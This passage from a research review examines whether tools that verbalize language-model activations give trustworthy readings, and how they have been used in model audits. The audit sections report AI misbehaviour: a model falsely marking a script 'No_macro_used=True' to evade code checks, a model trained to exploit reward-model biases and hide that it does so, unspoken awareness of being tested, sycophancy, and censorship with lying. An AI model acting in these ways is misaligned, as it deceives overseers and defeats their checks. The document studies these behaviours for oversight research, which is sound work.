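Dingeto's audit avoids this assumption by measuring only whether a claim affects the reconstruction:

dependence = score of the description − score with one claim changed

The reconstruction measurably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. This is a lower bound, because in a control test the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the descriptions barely lowered the reconstruction score, but masking their content words made it collapse, so the score seems to depend mostly on the general subject. A high score is good evidence that a description belongs to a particular activation, but weak evidence that any one statement in it is true.

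The strongest opposing evidence comes from edited descriptions. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a planned rhyme in a description, or replaced "reward" with "penalty", the target's behaviour changed roughly as expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word only had to make the reconstructor produce a different direction. The evidence about that direction's role came from adding it to the target's activations and observing the output. A word that produced the same direction but described its role wrongly would have scored just as well.

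They are right about the score, but the reward experiment shows that a description can be informative about a state's role. The edit changed the target's choices in the way the description implied, although this does not show that the state was a belief.

### What the first summaries leave behind

An NLA's errors may also come from its warm-start summaries, which Claude writes without access to the activation. The prompt asks Claude to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" where the text stops, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this wording is deliberately leading. The verbalizer could therefore learn from Claude's summaries to describe thoughts, whether or not the activation encodes any.

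An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B tested how much the summaries matter. In one version, every summary ended with the claim that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence from the NLA's descriptions within 100 steps, probably because the claim took up space without helping reconstruction.

Training did much less to correct false content. Another version was trained on summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. It finished with an FVE of 0.68, almost as high as the 0.70 of an NLA trained on ordinary summaries, but a judge rated only 0.7% of its claims as plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary NLA. The ordinary NLA's share had fallen from 21% at the start of reinforcement learning.

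One likely reason is that Claude's false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly. Reconstruction depends mostly on the part of a description about the last token, so the rest can be wrong with little effect on it. The experiment used one small model and less training data than the released NLA. Still, it shows that a developer cannot use FVE to tell whether the starting summaries were good.

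### Asking several times and keeping what agrees

The easiest remedy is to sample several readings of the same activation and compare them, which needs no extra training. The interpreter chooses its words partly at random, so its answers can differ. If the activation clearly encodes something, most of the answers should agree on it, while invented details should vary.

Bauer and colleagues tested this on the Taboo models. Their oracle named the secret word 46.6% of the time. They then sampled ten answers for each item and kept the result only if at least eight agreed. The rule kept 19.4% of items, and 94.3% of the answers it kept were right.

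For every 100 items, this rule keeps about 19 answers, of which 18 are right. Accepting every answer would give about 47 right and 53 wrong, so the rule avoids about 52 errors but discards about 28 correct answers. A lower threshold keeps more answers, including more wrong ones. An auditor looking for leads might prefer that, while someone about to act on a single reading should use the stricter rule.

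Agreement between samples measures how consistent the reader is, and a reader can be consistently wrong. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answered "No" to yes-or-no questions whatever the activation was. Ten samples would then agree, but their agreement would not be evidence that the answer is right. On one test for sycophancy, meaning telling users what they want to hear, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" ranked a sycophantic case above a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time. For such questions, comparing this gap across many activations is better than counting answers.

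### A short period of rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by changing the training reward. They took NLAs that had finished 500 steps of reinforcement learning and trained them for 50 more with Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge. The judge received the text, four possible continuations and a group of descriptions of the same activation, and gave each description a score s from 1 to 9. The extra reward was

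0.0213 · (s − 5) / 4

A score of 9 adds 0.0213 to the usual reconstruction reward, a score of 5 adds nothing, and a score of 1 subtracts 0.0213. Bazzani and Mossing chose 0.0213 so that the judge's scores accounted for about half of the variation in reward. Specific claims raised the reward most when they were correct and lowered it most when they were wrong. Vague but true statements added almost nothing.

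The 50 steps made checkable claims substantially more accurate. The NLAs became somewhat worse at naming a concept that the researchers had added to the target's activations, but showed no other meaningful losses.

In earlier runs, Bazzani and Mossing had penalised false claims throughout training. The NLA made fewer of them, but mainly because its descriptions became less specific. It described the Korean event as having a "likely university setting involving students", without naming the university. That is more accurate than naming the wrong one, but hardly more useful. The short version raised the judge's vagueness score only from 3.2 to 3.6.

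The judge can check claims only against the text and its possible continuations. Its instructions are to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, so the extra training does not directly make those claims more accurate. The training might even encourage the verbalizer to devote more of its limited length to the text. Denamganaï suggests instead rewarding descriptions for separating true accounts of an activation from closely matched false ones. That would target the weakness in the reconstruction score more directly, but someone would still need to know which accounts were true.

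### Rebuilding a range of activations

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task. An ordinary reconstructor makes one guess for each description, and the best guess depends only on the average of all the activations that fit the description. A description can therefore rule out many possibilities without increasing the reward.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down. But the average of right and left is zero, and so is the average of all four directions, so the best single guess has an expected squared error of 2 with or without the description. Scoring by that error therefore gives the description no credit for being informative.

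Their method, *Flow-NLA*, gives the reconstructor a noisy version of the activation as well as the description:

noisy activation = a · h + b · noise, where a² + b² = 1

The reconstructor has to separate the noise from the true vector. If the true vector points right, noise might move it to a point halfway between right and up. Without the description, the best estimate is a compromise between the two. The word "horizontal" in the description rules out up, so the estimate moves towards right and the error falls. Flow-NLA adds up the errors over a range of noise levels and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the total small. Training is otherwise largely the same as for an ordinary NLA.

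The table gives the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support.

| Target model | Released NLA | NLA retrained by Lek and colleagues | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | None | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as those of the retrained NLAs for classifying the source text. They were slightly worse for predicting whether Qwen or Apertus would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification, and slightly better for predicting what Gemma would do. They also had fewer writing defects, such as repetition and contradictions.

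Flow-NLA mainly prevented the rise in unsupported claims that Lek and colleagues saw during ordinary training, but most claims still had no support. The new reward does not compare claims with the text either, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it can still favour unsupported wording. They also caution that the runs differed in other ways, so the new reward may not explain the whole improvement.

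### Training the target so that its activations are easier to read

No change to the reader can recover a fact that the activation does not encode. Dingeto tried rewarding a verbalizer for claims that affected reconstruction, but it mostly learned to restructure its sentences. Dingeto therefore proposes training the target model itself, with a method called RECAP. Developers choose some content in advance and add small linear classifiers that must predict it from the target's activations:

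loss = language-model loss + w · error of the added classifiers

The weight w sets how much the classifiers influence training. Because their errors also change the target's weights, the target learns to keep the chosen content in a form that a linear classifier can extract. Dingeto measured the result with newly trained probes, in case the target and the original classifiers had merely adapted to each other.

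The first tests used text generated from templates, so the correct content was always known. Ordinary NLAs developed private codes in all five runs, in which reconstruction depended on false words. A separately trained reconstructor exposed the codes because it responded differently to those words. With RECAP, no codes appeared, and new verbalizers stated the chosen content correctly almost every time.

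The gains were smaller in Pythia-160M, a language model that Dingeto trained further on real text. With 64 chosen words, RECAP increased the prediction error by 0.010 nats, or about a 1% rise in perplexity, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Of the words that a verbalizer listed as being in the text, 44% to 46% were there, compared with about 6% without RECAP. Choosing 512 words increased the error much more, by 0.14 to 0.20 nats.

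Probes did better than the verbalizer. With RECAP, a new probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without it. Dingeto then simulated an adversary that inserted into descriptions the false words that lowered the reconstruction score least. The probe on the RECAP model still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, while the probe on the ordinary model fell to 51%, about chance. The adversary edits only the description, so it cannot change the activation that the probe reads.

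RECAP helps only with content that developers choose beforehand. It could make it easier to verify a known list of facts, though a probe can do most of that checking, and it offers little help in finding a plan that nobody thought to look for. The effect fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers stay in place. The target can also encode the chosen content without using it. When Dingeto altered the relevant activations, the target's behaviour hardly changed.

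### What to do with a description

Anyone using an interpreter's description should first check its claims about the text against the text itself. This removes many errors and gives the interpreter's error rate on that kind of material. Šekrst and Geld recommend treating this rate as a minimum for the claims that nobody can check. If half the checkable claims are false, there is no reason to trust a claim about the larger model's intentions any more than those.

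The next step is to generate several more descriptions of the same activation and of the activations at neighbouring tokens. A theme that appears in most of them deserves more confidence than a name or quotation that appears once. However, repetition across neighbouring tokens is weaker evidence than it looks, because their activations share much of their content and the same interpreter model writes every description.

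Claims about the text should then be separated from claims about what the model is doing. "The user is upset" is a claim about the text, while "the model is deciding to soften bad news" assigns the activation a role in the model's processing. Readers tend to combine the two in one sentence, but a correct claim about the user is weak evidence that the model has made such a decision.

Testing a claim about a role requires an intervention, and Šekrst and Geld propose one that uses the NLA's reconstructor. In the example about bad news, an auditor would change the claim to say that the model is deciding to be blunt, run both versions through the reconstructor and measure how much the outputs differ. If they barely differ, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim, although the claim could still be true. If they do differ, the auditor can add the difference to the target's activation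 and see whether the target's replies become blunter.

This test is more informative if the auditor writes down the expected change in advance and compares it with the effect of a random direction of the same length. As in the reward experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the edit should not contain the words expected in the output. Changing a single word moves the reconstruction very little, so averaging the difference over several descriptions, as they did, also helps. If the property is easy to name, a probe trained on separate examples provides another check.

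Some claims will remain uncertain even after a successful intervention. For example, making a prompt more realistic may reduce descriptions of the model as believing it is being tested, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the same would happen if the activation encoded only that the prompt looked artificial. The auditor can then report that the model distinguishes realistic prompts from artificial ones and leave the belief as a hypothesis. That may be enough to decide what to investigate next, but an audit that could block a model's release or clear it of deception should not rest on the description alone.

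## Testing whether a reading adds to the visible text

A reading can be true and still add nothing to the text. Suppose an activation oracle receives the activation for the last token of the spider sentence and outputs "The target is thinking about a spider's legs." The oracle may have found the concept of a spider in the activation. Or it may have used text inversion, which means recovering the words "the animal that spins webs has" from the activation and inferring the rest itself, as any capable language model could. The answer is the same either way, but if it came from text inversion, it is no evidence that the target's activation encoded the concept of a spider.

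In principle, someone could recover the visible text exactly from the full sequence of a model's final-layer activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) cites a result that two different texts never produce the same sequence. Recovering text from a single activation is much harder, but one activation often reveals something about the words around it. Context prediction, the largest part of the oracles' training, also teaches them to infer nearby text from activations.

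Researchers use three controls to find out where an answer comes from:

| Control | What follows if the answers are just as good |
|---|---|
| Give a language model the text and the question, but no activation | The reading adds nothing for someone who has the text |
| Give the reader the question, but no activation | The answers come from the question or the reader's own knowledge |
| Ask about something the text does not reveal | Text inversion cannot explain the answers |

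A reader can fail the text comparison and still report correctly what an activation encodes. A copy of the target computes the same activations when it reads the text, so it may use the same information. Bauer and colleagues trained such a copy on their oracle's tasks, with text in place of activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison only once, early in the project, and do not treat it as strong evidence. They write that if the result held on every task, oracles would still be useful for finding out what a particular activation contains, but would be no better than the text for monitoring.

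### Facts that a text-only model can also supply

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) applied the text control to the factual questions on which the LatentQA reader had beaten probes and Patchscopes, such as naming a country's currency. The table gives average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
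|---|---|---|
| LatentQA reader | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The same model with the text and no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Li and colleagues then tested whether text inversion could produce such scores. They trained one model to rebuild the text from Llama's layer-15 activations and had an ordinary copy of Llama answer the questions from the rebuilt text. With activations for every token, this method also averaged 0.64. The experiment does not prove that the LatentQA reader used text inversion, but it could have got its score that way, so its success on these questions is weak evidence that it can read anything beyond the input.

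### Answers from the reader's own knowledge

Li and colleagues also wrote PersonaQA, the set of facts about invented people that researchers later used to test activation oracles. They fine-tuned the target, but not the reader, on these facts, so a correct answer should have to come from the activations. In one version, the facts fit the names, so a model could often guess a person's country from the name. The LatentQA reader named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts between people, this fell to 3%, and the reader's answers matched the original facts more often than the ones the target had learned. In a version where both the names and the facts were made up, the reader scored zero on all six kinds of fact.

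The reverse test gave a similar result. Li and colleagues trained a reader on the made-up facts and gave it activations from a target that had never encountered them. The reader still answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the kind of fact. These experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters and older readers. Activation oracles later did somewhat better on PersonaQA but still got most of the facts wrong.

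In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested an oracle with and without the target model's activations. The target, a Qwen3 model, has learned facts about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests but refuses to discuss them or lies about them. Over three topics, the oracle detected the censorship in 5 of 9 attempts with activations and 7 of 9 without them. A plain copy of Qwen that had only the transcript detected it in 5 of 9. The oracle starts as a copy of Qwen, so it has already learned the censored facts, and Jakkli and colleagues suspect that oracle training partly removes its tendency to withhold them. Nine attempts per setup are too few to rank the three, but the correct answers clearly did not depend on the activations.

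### The same text with different states behind it

The cleanest control keeps the text fixed and changes the model. Torrielli and colleagues gave identical prompts to copies of a model that each had a different secret Taboo word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). None of these words appeared in the prompts. The NLA for the original model named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of the token positions in the shared text, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Text inversion would have produced the same answer for every copy.

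Jakkli and colleagues found similar evidence for oracles. They added a weak "pirate" direction to a target's activations, which hardly changed its reply about its day. A language model that read the reply detected nothing unusual, but the oracle described the target as contemplating "the mysteries of the sea".

In both experiments, researchers had put an unusual concept into the model. The oracle did much worse with states that arose in ordinary use. In one test, Qwen3-32B worked on puzzles, some of which lacked a necessary fact. Jakkli and colleagues took short neutral phrases from its work on the complete puzzles, such as "That means we only need to", and inserted them into its work on the incomplete ones. The oracle received activations for the same words in both cases, but the model was missing information only in the second. The oracle gave the same answer for both cases in 53 of 54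 pairs, and reported missing information in more than half of the cases where nothing was missing. Without a probe on the same activations, it is unclear whether those phrases encoded the model's confusion.

In another test, the oracle had to name the answer to an arithmetic problem before Qwen wrote it. It kept giving numbers such as 10 and 12, whether the true answer was −8,369 or 138. Jakkli and colleagues note that the right number might have ranked high among the oracle's other possible outputs, but they did not check this.

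The result on sycophancy is more disputed. Jakkli and colleagues collected moral questions on which a hint about the user's opinion reliably changed Qwen's answer, but its written reasoning never mentioned the user. The oracle had to distinguish these responses from ones written without the hint. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a random response written with the hint is ranked above a random one written without it, so 0.5 is guessing. The oracle reached 0.60 when given the whole response and did worse at most other positions. A probe reached 0.77, but this is probably too high because they scored it on its training data.

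Bauer and colleagues reply that such near-chance results are largely due to the scoring method. On their own sycophancy test, described earlier, the original oracle's accuracy was only 0.50 because it tended to answer "No", but its AUC was 0.83. Scoring explains only part of the failure, because the 0.60 was already an AUC. The rest of the gap may come from differences between the two tests. The reply may apply better to the puzzles, where Jakkli and colleagues counted only the oracle's stated verdicts and could have missed a difference in how strongly it favored one answer.

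Jakkli and colleagues also asked the oracle why Qwen was about to reconsider a step, at 2,300 points where the preceding text did not make the reason obvious. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after excluding those that a language model could give from the preceding text. In 15 cases, they then rewrote the earlier reasoning so that Qwen reconsidered for a different reason, without changing the tokens that the oracle read. The oracle's answer changed to match the new reason in 8 cases, but each time it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens.

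The oracle had only a few tokens in this test, which may have put it at a disadvantage. In Bauer and colleagues' similar test, the original oracle did better with 50 tokens than Qwen3-8B did with the full text. This is some evidence of a real gain, although a stronger model might have done better with the text.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of Jakkli and colleagues' work, recommends that every evaluation of an oracle include a run without activations and tasks that control for text inversion. Bauer and colleagues built one such control into AObench. The control gives the oracle identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. Their new training methods raised the score on it considerably.

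### Predicting what a changed prompt would do

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers help auditors work out why a model did something. Their method, CHIVE, finds unexpected behaviour in a target model's replies, mostly to prompts from real users, and then edits the prompts to find the cause.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma wrote that the call returns 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When Claude Opus 4.6, which ran the investigation, renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

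Each edit gives a question with a known answer, which is whether that change to the prompt would shift how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Renaming the inputs lowered the error rate from 87% to 3%, so the answer for that edit is yes. To avoid borderline cases, Karvonen and colleagues used only edits that changed the rate by at least 50 points ("yes") or by at most 15 ("no"). The "no" cases are difficult because Opus had selected each edit as promising enough to try. The researchers also removed cases with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results they could not reproduce, which left 1,294 questions about Gemma.

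Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability of "yes" from the transcript and a description of the edit. In other runs, it could also call one of three tools up to five times. It could ask an activation oracle about a chosen part of the transcript, get NLA descriptions of up to 32 tokens per call, or get the labels of the most active sparse autoencoder features at up to 32 tokens. The researchers repeated the experiment with two other models as predictors. The table gives the AUC.

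| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With the activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With the NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With the sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any model's predictions, and two made Gemini's much worse. Karvonen and colleagues found the same for a second target, Qwen3-8B. More tool calls did not help, nor did giving Opus the NLA's description of every token in short transcripts. Claude Fable 5 adjusted the prompts and settings for each tool overnight and found no improvement.

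The readings usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues found that, among 479 questions where the edit changed the behaviour, the NLA descriptions Opus requested stated that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour in only 3 (0.6%). Checking every token in the transcripts raised this to 1.2%. Weaker hints of this link appeared in 47% of these cases, but also in 30% of those where the edit had no effect, and adding the hints to a prediction from the transcript improved its AUC by only 0.001.

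The readings did affect Opus's answers. With the NLA, Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on 10% to 16% of the questions, and more than 80% of those changes were to "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on questions where the edit had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on those where it had none, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

In one of the losses, Gemma had to look up streamers' goals on the video site Twitch and chose the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from elsewhere in the prompt, where it was the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would not affect the choice. With the transcript alone, Opus had leaned towards the correct answer.

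Karvonen and colleagues also examined whether readings suggest explanations that people would otherwise miss. They described the behaviour in four published NLA case studies, including the planned rhyme about the rabbit, and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 to guess the cause of each. Neither model had been trained on the NLA work. In every case, the cause the NLA had revealed was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers still expect readings to help with other searches, such as scanning many transcripts for anything strange.

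CHIVE has limits as a test of readers. Anyone who can run the target could try the edit and see the result, so the questions are proxies for harder ones that no edit can settle. The highest possible score is also unknown, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit. Still, if a reader cannot explain a mistake about a script, its explanations of things nobody can check deserve less trust.

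Karvonen and colleagues also used the edits to train target models to predict their own behaviour, and the trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8 did with the transcript. When they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. This conflicts with the earlier finding that a copy of the target is much better at predicting the effect of a hint, and the researchers are unsure why.

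### Whether activations contain the cause

The readers may have failed in CHIVE because the activations do not encode what would have happened under another prompt. Bazzani and Mossing give the same explanation for the lack of progress on their hint test. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, then one in which it marked a wrong option. When Qwen chose the wrong answer, they removed the mark and asked again to find out whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then had to distinguish errors caused by the mark from other errors, using an NLA description of the activation at the last mark.

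A smaller experiment in Sood's *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome* points to a different explanation. Sood tested two released NLAs on opinion survey questions, using prompts that put pressure on the target, for example by stating that most people had chosen a certain option. Sood then used a simple classifier to predict several facts from the words in the NLA's descriptions. Its AUC was 0.99 for the target's answer and 0.81 for the option that the pressure favoured, but only 0.60 for whether the pressure had changed the answer.

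The activations contained at least some of the missing information. On one dataset, a probe that used a single number from each activation reached 0.77, compared with 0.58 for the descriptions. Sood also added to each description a sentence stating whether the pressure had worked. A true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than a false one, so training doesn't reward the verbalizer for including this information. The classifier only compares words and could have missed subtler statements. But if the result holds more widely, training readers on questions about causes could help, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest using CHIVE's data for this.

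### Knowledge that the model cannot put into words

Readers have a clearer advantage when the target has picked up something from a text but cannot report it. Bazzani and Mossing tested this by having Qwen3-8B judge the author's age group for 901 blog posts, the book's period for 996 excerpts from old books, and the writer's native language for 849 English essays. These properties help a model predict the next word, but a chat model has probably had little training in stating them.

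Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen each question in 32 different ways, giving it either the text or only NLA descriptions of activations at four to eight random tokens. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions. Text inversion alone cannot easily explain this, because descriptions that only recovered parts of the text would give Qwen less information than the full text.

However, the descriptions may add information that did not come from the activations. The verbalizer first learned from summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it may have learned to mention clues about a writer that Qwen would ignore. A useful comparison would be a copy of Qwen trained to write similar descriptions from the text alone. If it did equally well, the gain would come from the training and not from access to the activations.

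The practical value of the NLA depends on whether a stronger model is available. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen was, so anyone with access to Opus would have had less need for the NLA in this case. No such alternative exists when the target is itself the strongest model. Bazzani and Mossing's questions would not work as a test for such a target, because it could answer them from the text. Someone would have to find properties that the target uses but cannot state.

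The same researchers ran a test closer to a real audit, using clerical tasks in which Qwen invented a missing fact. Some NLA descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records", while descriptions of honest transcripts suggested fabrication only about 1% of the time. The descriptions therefore provide real evidence of fabrication, but a person reading the transcript carefully could probably also notice that Qwen had no source for its claim.

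### Unwritten steps in mathematics

A model that answers a mathematics problem immediately leaves no written reasoning to compare with a reading. Bazzani and Mossing based one of their tests on earlier work by Hu and Greenblatt (2026), who asked whether NLA descriptions reveal the model's unwritten reasoning steps. They gave about 900 competition problems to three open models and read the activation at the last token before the answer.

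The best descriptions resembled worked solutions. For the slope of a line through two points, the description for Gemma-3-27B included the standard formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. Gemma answered 45 of the 123 easiest problems correctly. For these 45, 76% of the descriptions at least hinted at a suitable method, but only 16% resembled a chain of reasoning. For the 78 it got wrong, 14% hinted at a suitable method and about 1% resembled a chain of reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B gave similar results.

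Even these hints may come from the problem rather than the model's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation descriptions from the problem text, and the best of ten matched the real ones in reconstruction. The evidence is stronger for an activation oracle that reads Qwen3-8B. Given the activations for the problem's text, the oracle often wrote a fluent solution with the right answer, and it did so just as often when Qwen's own answer was badly wrong. It appears to have recovered the problem from the activations and solved it itself.

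One of Gemma's wrong answers shows how hard it is to confirm an explanation. Asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. The NLA's description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a type of composite number whose smallest example is 561. Editing this mistake out of the description and adding the resulting direction to Gemma's activations produced the correct answer. But the equivalent direction from an unrelated problem also corrected Gemma 17% of the time, and Claude Opus easily guessed the mistake without the description.

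### Which questions readers help with

An auditor who has the transcript should first give it to the strongest model available. That model will usually answer questions about the text, its author or the likely reason for a reply at least as well as current activation readers do. If the auditor can run the target model, editing the prompt gives better evidence about causes than a reading does. A full CHIVE investigation costs only about $1 to $2 in model fees.

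Interpreter models are more useful when the answer is in the larger model but not in its text. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers added concepts through fine-tuning or directly to the activations. For example, Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that NLAs were better than a method without access to the activations at detecting whether narrow fine-tuning had made a model misbehave more broadly, though other ways of comparing models did better still. Karvonen and colleagues explain why this advantage may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. A secret learned through fine-tuning stands out in a reading because nothing in the prompt accounts for it, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt.

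Some states fall between these cases because they leave no trace in the text but nobody planted them, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. Readers are most needed for these states, but the controls are also hardest to apply because there is no known answer to check the reading against. A reading can still suggest what to investigate. It is stronger evidence if it changes with the model's state while the text stays the same, and if the reader does not give the same answer without the activation.

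## What readers have found in audits of models

An audit is a search for hidden or unwanted behaviour in a model, usually before its release. The most detailed published accounts of audits that used NLAs come from Anthropic, which was testing its own models with its own tool. Outsiders cannot repeat most of this work because they have no access to Claude models' activations or training data.

### English questions, Russian answers

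Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. Two results from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the word "vodka" didn't cause this. Their NLA's descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before the word, and the model still replied in Russian after they changed "vodka" to "champagne".

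The researchers then counted how often the descriptions named each language in five conversations, each of which switched to a different language. The language of the reply appeared in the descriptions well before the model began writing in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. An NLA that merely tended to mention foreign languages would have named the wrong ones too.

The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was really a native speaker of the other language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worked out how training could have taught it this. If someone had translated a prompt into English but left the reply in the original language, the model could predict the reply's language only by guessing the user's native language from slight clues. They later found training examples of this kind.

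The faulty training examples strongly support the reading, because they exist whether or not the NLA's descriptions are accurate. Only retraining without them would show that they caused the problem. An auditor might also have suspected the training data from the behaviour alone, since Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude models could often guess the causes in published NLA case studies that way. But the readings also showed that the model had settled on a language while still reading the prompt, so the fault lay in how it interpreted the user.

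In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool researchers had rigged to return 492. The model gave the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. They used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an output, to check whether the model had worked out 491 early, but they did not check the conclusion about deception this way. The graph showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem and influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

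A reading from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview is harder to confirm. During training, the model had instructions not to use macros, but it used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* quotes NLA descriptions of the line as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". The model's written reasoning did not mention a checker. Anyone reading the script could have seen that the line was false, so the NLA mainly added a plausible motive, which a reader model could also have inferred from the code.

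### Measuring unspoken suspicion of a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, so auditors want to know how often models recognise tests. They can't rely on the model to mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two successive Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested without being asked only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

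Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used the NLA method described at the start to measure Opus 4.6's suspicion that it was being tested. They flagged a transcript if any of 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Another language model labeled the descriptions, and its labels matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 examples. The researchers then changed the situation in three ways that should affect the strength of this suspicion.

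They first compared evaluations with ordinary use. As mentioned at the start, the rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations and 4% in ordinary coding sessions. Anthropic reports rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The rate was below 1% on ordinary conversations from claude.ai. Two of the 50 ordinary coding sessions were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate for ordinary coding could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from ordinary coding.

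The higher rates are clearer, but they depend on what counts as suspicion. The judge accepted descriptions such as "Consistent with swebench task format", although a model can recognise a well-known benchmark's format without concluding that it is being tested.

In the second comparison, the researchers added a direction representing being in a test to the model's activations. They computed this direction by contrasting a prompt that announced a test with a matched prompt that did not. On all six evaluations, the flagged rate rose when they pushed the model towards this direction and fell when they pushed it away. This shows that the NLA can detect a representation of testing when the researchers strengthen it. It is weaker evidence about suspicion that arises naturally, because the verbalizer may be describing the added vector.

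The third comparison avoids this problem by changing only the prompts. Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. For example, an exam question about identifying a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The flagged rate was the same or lower on all 11 evaluations, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

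### Why the rate is only relative

The percentage of flagged transcripts depends heavily on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each description has a probability p of referring to a test, and the descriptions are independent, the chance of flagging a transcript from n tokens is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each description independently has a 0.1% chance of triggering a flag, sampling 50 tokens flags 4.9% of transcripts and sampling 200 flags 18.1%, even though the model's state is the same. Real descriptions from one transcript are not independent, but the rate would still rise with more samples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their flagging rule arbitrary, so two rates are comparable only if they come from the same procedure.

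The method can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. In the blackmail test, the model learns that an engineer who is having an affair plans to shut it down. The NLA's descriptions showed signs of suspicion in some transcripts where the model wrote nothing about a test. One description read, "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". But across all the blackmail transcripts, the NLA flagged suspicion in fewer cases than a judge did by reading the model's own text.

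Sampling explains part of this. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and any written mention of a test took up only a small part. If a response had 5,000 tokens and 50 of them expressed suspicion, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss all of them about 60% of the time. But the NLA's descriptions did not express suspicion even at tokens right next to the written mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not know how the written and NLA-measured forms of awareness are related, so a low rate from the NLA is not good evidence that a model believed the situation was real.

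### A contest to find a hidden motive

Readers might also help auditors find out why a model behaves oddly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits its grader's flaws. Its training documents described an invented study that listed 52 biases of reward models, which score replies during training. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

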